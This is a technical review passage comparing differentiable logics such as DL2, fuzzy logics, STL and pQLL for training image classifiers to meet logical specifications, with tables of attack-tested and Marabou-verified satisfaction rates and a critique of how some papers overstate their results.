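Capucci and colleagues plan to add quantifiers that integrate over a probability space. How much such a quantifier would guarantee depends on its hardness, p. Suppose it were the continuous counterpart of ∧, with loss (1/p) · log of the average of e^(p · loss) over all inputs. If the loss is −1 at almost every input and 5 at one input in a million, then with p = 1 the loss for the whole region would be about −1, which would not show the violations. With p = 10, the average is about 10^(−6) · e^50, so the loss would be about 3.6, which shows them. The quantifier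 would give the worst loss, 5, only in the limit p = ∞.

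## Do networks trained on these losses satisfy their specifications?

Training on a logical loss usually makes a network satisfy its specification much more often than training on data alone. However, formal verifiers often prove the specification for far fewer inputs than the number on which attacks find no violation. Published comparisons so far don't show that sound logics do better than unsound ones.

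Researchers use three measures of how well a network satisfies its specification. Constraint accuracy is the share of sampled inputs that obey the rule. Constraint security is the share of test inputs near which an attack such as PGD finds no violation. Verified satisfaction is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the rule holds throughout the surrounding region.

### DL2's results in 2019

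Fischer and colleagues trained image classifiers on cross-entropy plus the DL2 loss. The table shows four of their rules, each of which applies to every image in a region, not just the training images. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes and shoes.

| Rule | Dataset | Correct predictions, data only | Correct predictions, DL2 | Rule obeyed, data only | Rule obeyed, DL2 |
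|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct class keeps a high probability near each image | CIFAR-10 | 92.18% | 92.18% | 0% | 99.95% |
| Outputs change by less than L times the change in input | Fashion-MNIST | 92.79% | 81.10% | 0% | 98.64% |
| A car scores higher as a truck than as a dog | CIFAR-10 | 91.89% | 88.99% | 50.47% | 99.42% |
| Between two images, outputs lie between the two outputs | Fashion-MNIST | 88.58% | 87.77% | 21.24% | 53.16% |

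In every row, DL2 raised the share that satisfied the rule, though the last rule still failed almost half the time. These figures come from testing and searching, not from proofs.

A rule can also replace some of the labels. On CIFAR-100, Fischer and colleagues trained a network on labels for 20% of the images. They used another 60% without labels, applying a rule that the total probability of a group of classes, such as people, must be very small or very large. The share of test images that obeyed the rule rose from 74.80% to 90.85%, and accuracy rose from 45.20% to 47.40%. In another experiment, a network learned the shortest distances in 15-node graphs from a logical description of distance, without labels. Its mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.0895 for a network trained on the correct distances.

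### Attacks and proofs disagree

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints*, used the verifier Marabou to check networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They required the output for the correct class to stay above a threshold for every image within ε = 0.4 of the original. They gave Marabou 30 seconds for each of 500 randomly chosen images.

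| Training | Correct predictions | No violation found by attack | Proved at ε = 0.2 | Proved at ε = 0.3 | Proved at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 96.50% | 79.68% | 3 of 444 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| DL2 | 93.07% | 100% | 384 of 413 | 183 of 331 | 73 of 356 |
| Fuzzy logic | 94.87% | 100% | 368 of 397 | 157 of 301 | 27 of 293 |

The attack found no violations in the networks trained with either logic, but Marabou proved the rule at ε = 0.4 for only 20.51% of the images in the DL2 row and 9.22% in the fuzzy row. These percentages are based on totals below 500, which probably leave out images on which Marabou ran out of time. Of all 500 images, it proved the rule for 14.6% and 5.4%. Proofs were much more common at ε = 0.2, half the distance used in training.

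The rule in this experiment is a single comparison with no "and" or "or", so the two logics differ only in how they turn that comparison into a number. The results therefore can't show how the logics' connectives compare.

### The comparison that includes pQLL

*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) compares pQLL with DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics. It uses small convolutional networks, with 4 and 8 channels, so that Marabou can check them. It trains them for 100 epochs with the same settings for every logic and repeats each run with five random seeds. The attack is AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Marabou again has 30 seconds per image.

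The hardest rule, classification robustness, requires the correct class to score at least as high as every other class for all images within ε = 0.2. The table gives the MNIST results, with hardness 5 for STL and pQLL and exponent 2 for Yager logic. Each network was tested with two attacks, one built from its own training loss and one from the pQLL loss.

| Training | Correct predictions | No violation, own attack | No violation, pQLL attack | Proved | Undecided |
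|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 97.6% | n/a | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Product | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6% | 92.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Yager | 97.5% | 93.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| pQLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

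The networks trained with fuzzy losses look secure only against attacks that use the same losses. A fuzzy loss is flat wherever the rule holds, so an attack that starts at a correctly classified image stalls. Training used the same search to find inputs, and the search rarely found a violation. The logical term therefore had little effect, and the networks ended up about as fragile as those trained on data alone.

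The results vary widely between runs. DL2's 10.4% has a standard deviation of 21.6 points, which is consistent with one run near 50% and four near zero. The standard deviation for pQLL is 23.2 points.

The next table gives the share of images for which Marabou proved the other rules, again with hardness 5. Each dice image shows three faces of a die, and the rules require a network to predict at most one, or exactly one, of each pair of opposite faces.

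| Rule | Data only | DL2 | Fuzzy logics | STL | pQLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class scores above a threshold, MNIST | 2.0% | 24.2% | not tested | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Correct class scores above a threshold, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0% | 15.2% | not tested | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Clothes score higher as clothes than as any footwear, and vice versa | 19.0% | 31.0% | not tested | 25.8% | 87.2% |
| Not both opposite faces, dice | 12.4% | 13.5% | 11.8–12.9% | 73.5% | 69.7% |
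| Exactly one of two opposite faces, dice | 6.2% | 3.2% | 2.9–5.9% | 10.6% | 14.7% |

Capucci and colleagues overstate this study's results when they cite it as finding that none of the most popular differentiable logics turns a low logical loss into good verification results. STL reached 93.4% and 99.0% on the threshold rule and 73.5% on one of the dice rules. Their claim is fair for classification robustness and the clothing rule, where every logic except pQLL did badly. They also call the evaluation independent, although two of its four authors, Capucci and Komendantskaya, co-wrote the theory paper.

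The study's introduction has a similar problem. It reports substantially higher verified rates for pQLL than for any competing logic on every constraint, but pQLL ties with STL on the threshold rule, and on "not both" pQLL's best result at any hardness is 82.9%, compared with 82.4% for STL.

The high scores on the threshold rule are also weak evidence of robustness. The rule applies to the logits, the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities. Adding the same number to all ten logits changes neither the predictions nor the cross-entropy, but a large enough number raises the correct class's logit above any threshold. A network can therefore satisfy the rule and still change its answer when the image changes slightly. Fischer and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the threshold to the log-probability instead.

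### Does soundness predict the results?

Comparing the four fuzzy logics in the MNIST table, which all have 0.0% proved, doesn't test soundness, because all four are sound for this particular rule. With the standard negation 1 − x, Gödel and product logic are sound, while Łukasiewicz and Yager logic are not. But the rule uses only comparisons and "and". The study encodes each comparison as an implication that has the value 1 only when the comparison holds, and in all four logics a conjunction has the value 1 only if every part does.

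The "exactly one" rule for dice contains "or", but it barely tests soundness either. Suppose the outputs for two opposite faces are probabilities x and y, and the network predicts a face when its probability is above 0.5. Łukasiewicz logic gives the rule full truth whenever x + y = 1. This is correct for 0.7 and 0.3, and wrong only when both are 0.5, because the network then predicts neither face. The proved shares were 2.9% for Gödel, 3.4% for product, 5.9% for Łukasiewicz and 3.4% for Yager, all with standard deviations of at least 3 points. The test set has only 68 images, so a gap of 3 points is about two images.

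For the "not both" rule, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz rows match the data-only row exactly in prediction accuracy, proved share and undecided share, including the standard deviations. Either the logical term never changed the weights in those runs or the table repeats figures by mistake. Either way, these rows can't be used to compare the logics.

Flinkow and colleagues ran one experiment where soundness could matter more. Road-sign classifiers had to give each group of related signs a total probability that was either very high or very low, a requirement that contains an "or" of two comparisons. With the fuzzy comparison rule that Affeldt and colleagues use, and thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95, Łukasiewicz logic rates the requirement as fully true at a probability of 0.8, even though 0.8 violates it. Yet Flinkow and colleagues found that training with any of the logics generally improved satisfaction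 significantly, as measured with samples and attacks, not proofs.

They also scored the fuzzy logics on tautologies, formulas that are true whatever the truth values of their parts. They averaged each tautology's value over all inputs between 0 and 1, so a perfect score is 1. Łukasiewicz logic scored 0.93 on average, compared with 0.78 for a logic based on the product and 0.60 for Gödel logic. Łukasiewicz logic does well partly because its "or" adds truth values, which always gives P ∨ ¬P the value 1. The same addition makes it unsound, so a logic can score well on tautologies and still be unsound.

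The logics differ most clearly on the threshold rule, where soundness plays no part. If s is the score of the correct class and δ is the threshold, DL2's loss is max(δ − s, 0), while STL and pQLL use δ − s without clipping at zero. Training on the unclipped loss keeps raising s after the rule holds, which builds a margin, and the unclipped loss doesn't stall the attack as DL2's does. On MNIST, the proved share was 24.2% with clipping and 93.4% without. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the margin from the effect of the better attack.

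Several other things change along with the logic. The pQLL comparison reports inconclusive results from its attempt to separate the effect of the range of values from the effect of approximating min and max. It also used the same untuned training settings for every logic, which may suit some better than others. Affeldt and colleagues argue that such experiments can't give a clear, principled answer about which logic to develop. A better test of soundness would train on rules with many disjunctions, use the same strong attack for every logic, and change only the operation for "or".

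### The best loss never reaches zero

pQLL did best on classification robustness with a loss that is positive for every network. For the correct class c, the rule is a conjunction of the comparisons s_c ≥ s_i over all ten classes i, where s_i is the score of class i. As the study writes the rule, this includes the comparison of c with itself, which has loss 0. The loss for the whole conjunction is

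(1/p) · log(1 + the sum of e^(p·(s_i − s_c)) over the other nine classes).

The sum is always positive, so the loss is too, even when the correct class has by far the highest score. No network can therefore reach zero, the value at which the specification counts as satisfied.

With p = 1, this formula is the cross-entropy, so training on it at the inputs that an attack finds is ordinary adversarial training, which people used to make classifiers robust before differentiable logics. For other values of p, the formula multiplies the scores by p, computes the cross-entropy, and divides the result by p. pQLL's success on this rule is therefore evidence that cross-entropy is a good loss for robustness, but weaker evidence that pQLL's connectives help on rules with a different structure.

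STL needs the self-comparison removed because its conjunction is at most 0 when one part is 0. With the self-comparison included, the value would stay at 0 whenever the rule holds, and the gradient would vanish.

### Competition with the data

The logical loss can also stay above zero because it competes with the loss for fitting the data. Suppose that the data ask for y1 = 5, the specification requires y1 ≤ 4, and training minimises

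(y1 − 5)² + w · max(y1 − 4, 0),

where w is the weight of the logical loss. With w = 1 the minimum is at y1 = 4.5, so the network violates the rule by 0.5. With w = 2 or more, the minimum is at y1 = 4 and the logical loss is exactly zero.

The result changes if the logical loss is the square of the excess, which is zero at exactly the same outputs. The minimum is then at 4 + 1/(1 + w), which is 4.1 for w = 9 and 4.01 for w = 99. It never reaches 4, because the slope of the squared excess approaches zero near the threshold while the slope of the data loss does not. Both logical losses are adequate, but only the unsquared excess can reach zero when minimized together with the data loss.

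The pQLL comparison sets the weight automatically. In each update, it scales the gradient of the logical loss to half the length of the gradient of the data loss. This stops a logic from dominating just because its values are large, but it also gives priority to the data. Even if the two gradients point in opposite directions, their sum still points along the data gradient, at half its length. A small step of plain gradient descent therefore always lowers the data loss. It raises the logical loss whenever the two gradients are more than 120 degrees apart. (The optimiser in the study, AdamW, rescales each step, so this describes its behaviour only approximately.)

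A larger weight may reduce accuracy. In the pQLL comparison, the networks with the highest proved share on the clothing rule, 97.4%, classified 84.4% of images correctly, compared with 87.4% for networks trained on data alone. Fischer and colleagues suspect that the drops in accuracy in their experiments reflect a known conflict between accuracy and robustness.

Some specifications are impossible to satisfy. If pixels range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, an image whose pixels are all 0.5 lies within ε of every other image. A rule that the correct class must score strictly highest everywhere within ε of each image would therefore require every class to score strictly highest on that grey image. A network can also satisfy a specification without classifying well. Classification robustness allows ties, so a network that gives all ten classes the same score satisfies it everywhere but can't tell the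 digits apart. A high satisfaction rate therefore means little unless accuracy is also reported.

### Training that aims for a proof

Certified training is one way to narrow the gap between attacks and proofs. It minimises an upper bound on the worst loss in a region, rather than the loss at the input an attack finds. Wong and Kolter built such a loss for robustness in 2018. Flinkow and colleagues list certified training as future work for differentiable logics.

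In *Learning Subject to Constraints via Abstract Gradient Descent*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep the specification as a true-or-false function, with no logical loss, and search for weights that make it true. Their method alternates between finding a range of weights that would fit the data better and removing any part of that range where some input violates the specification.

Their example has a single weight p. The goal is to minimise 2/p + p, subject to the rule that 0.5 < x·p < 1 for every x between 0.4 and 0.75. Gradient descent on the objective alone ends at p = √2, about 1.41, which breaks the rule because 0.74 · 1.41 is above 1. The new method starts at p = 2, repeatedly excludes ranges of p, and ends at 1.32, where the rule holds.

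Yu and colleagues applied the method to MNIST with a network of 8,542 weights. The network contains logical operations, rounding and remainders, which the method can handle because it doesn't need derivatives. They report that the network fits 99.8% of the digits and satisfies properties such as robustness and invariance to zooming.

The method is sound but incomplete. If it finishes, the weights satisfy the specification, but its approximations can keep it from ever finishing. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues therefore drop the specification after 50 rounds of alternation or 100 rounds of refinement, and then fit only the data. A user has to check whether a run dropped the specification, because the resulting network then has no guarantee.

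DeepSaDe also builds the guarantee into training, which makes training much slower. In the pQLL comparison, checking the networks after training was slow too, even though they were very small. All the training took about 3 days and 17 hours of computing, and the verification took about 8 days and 19 hours.
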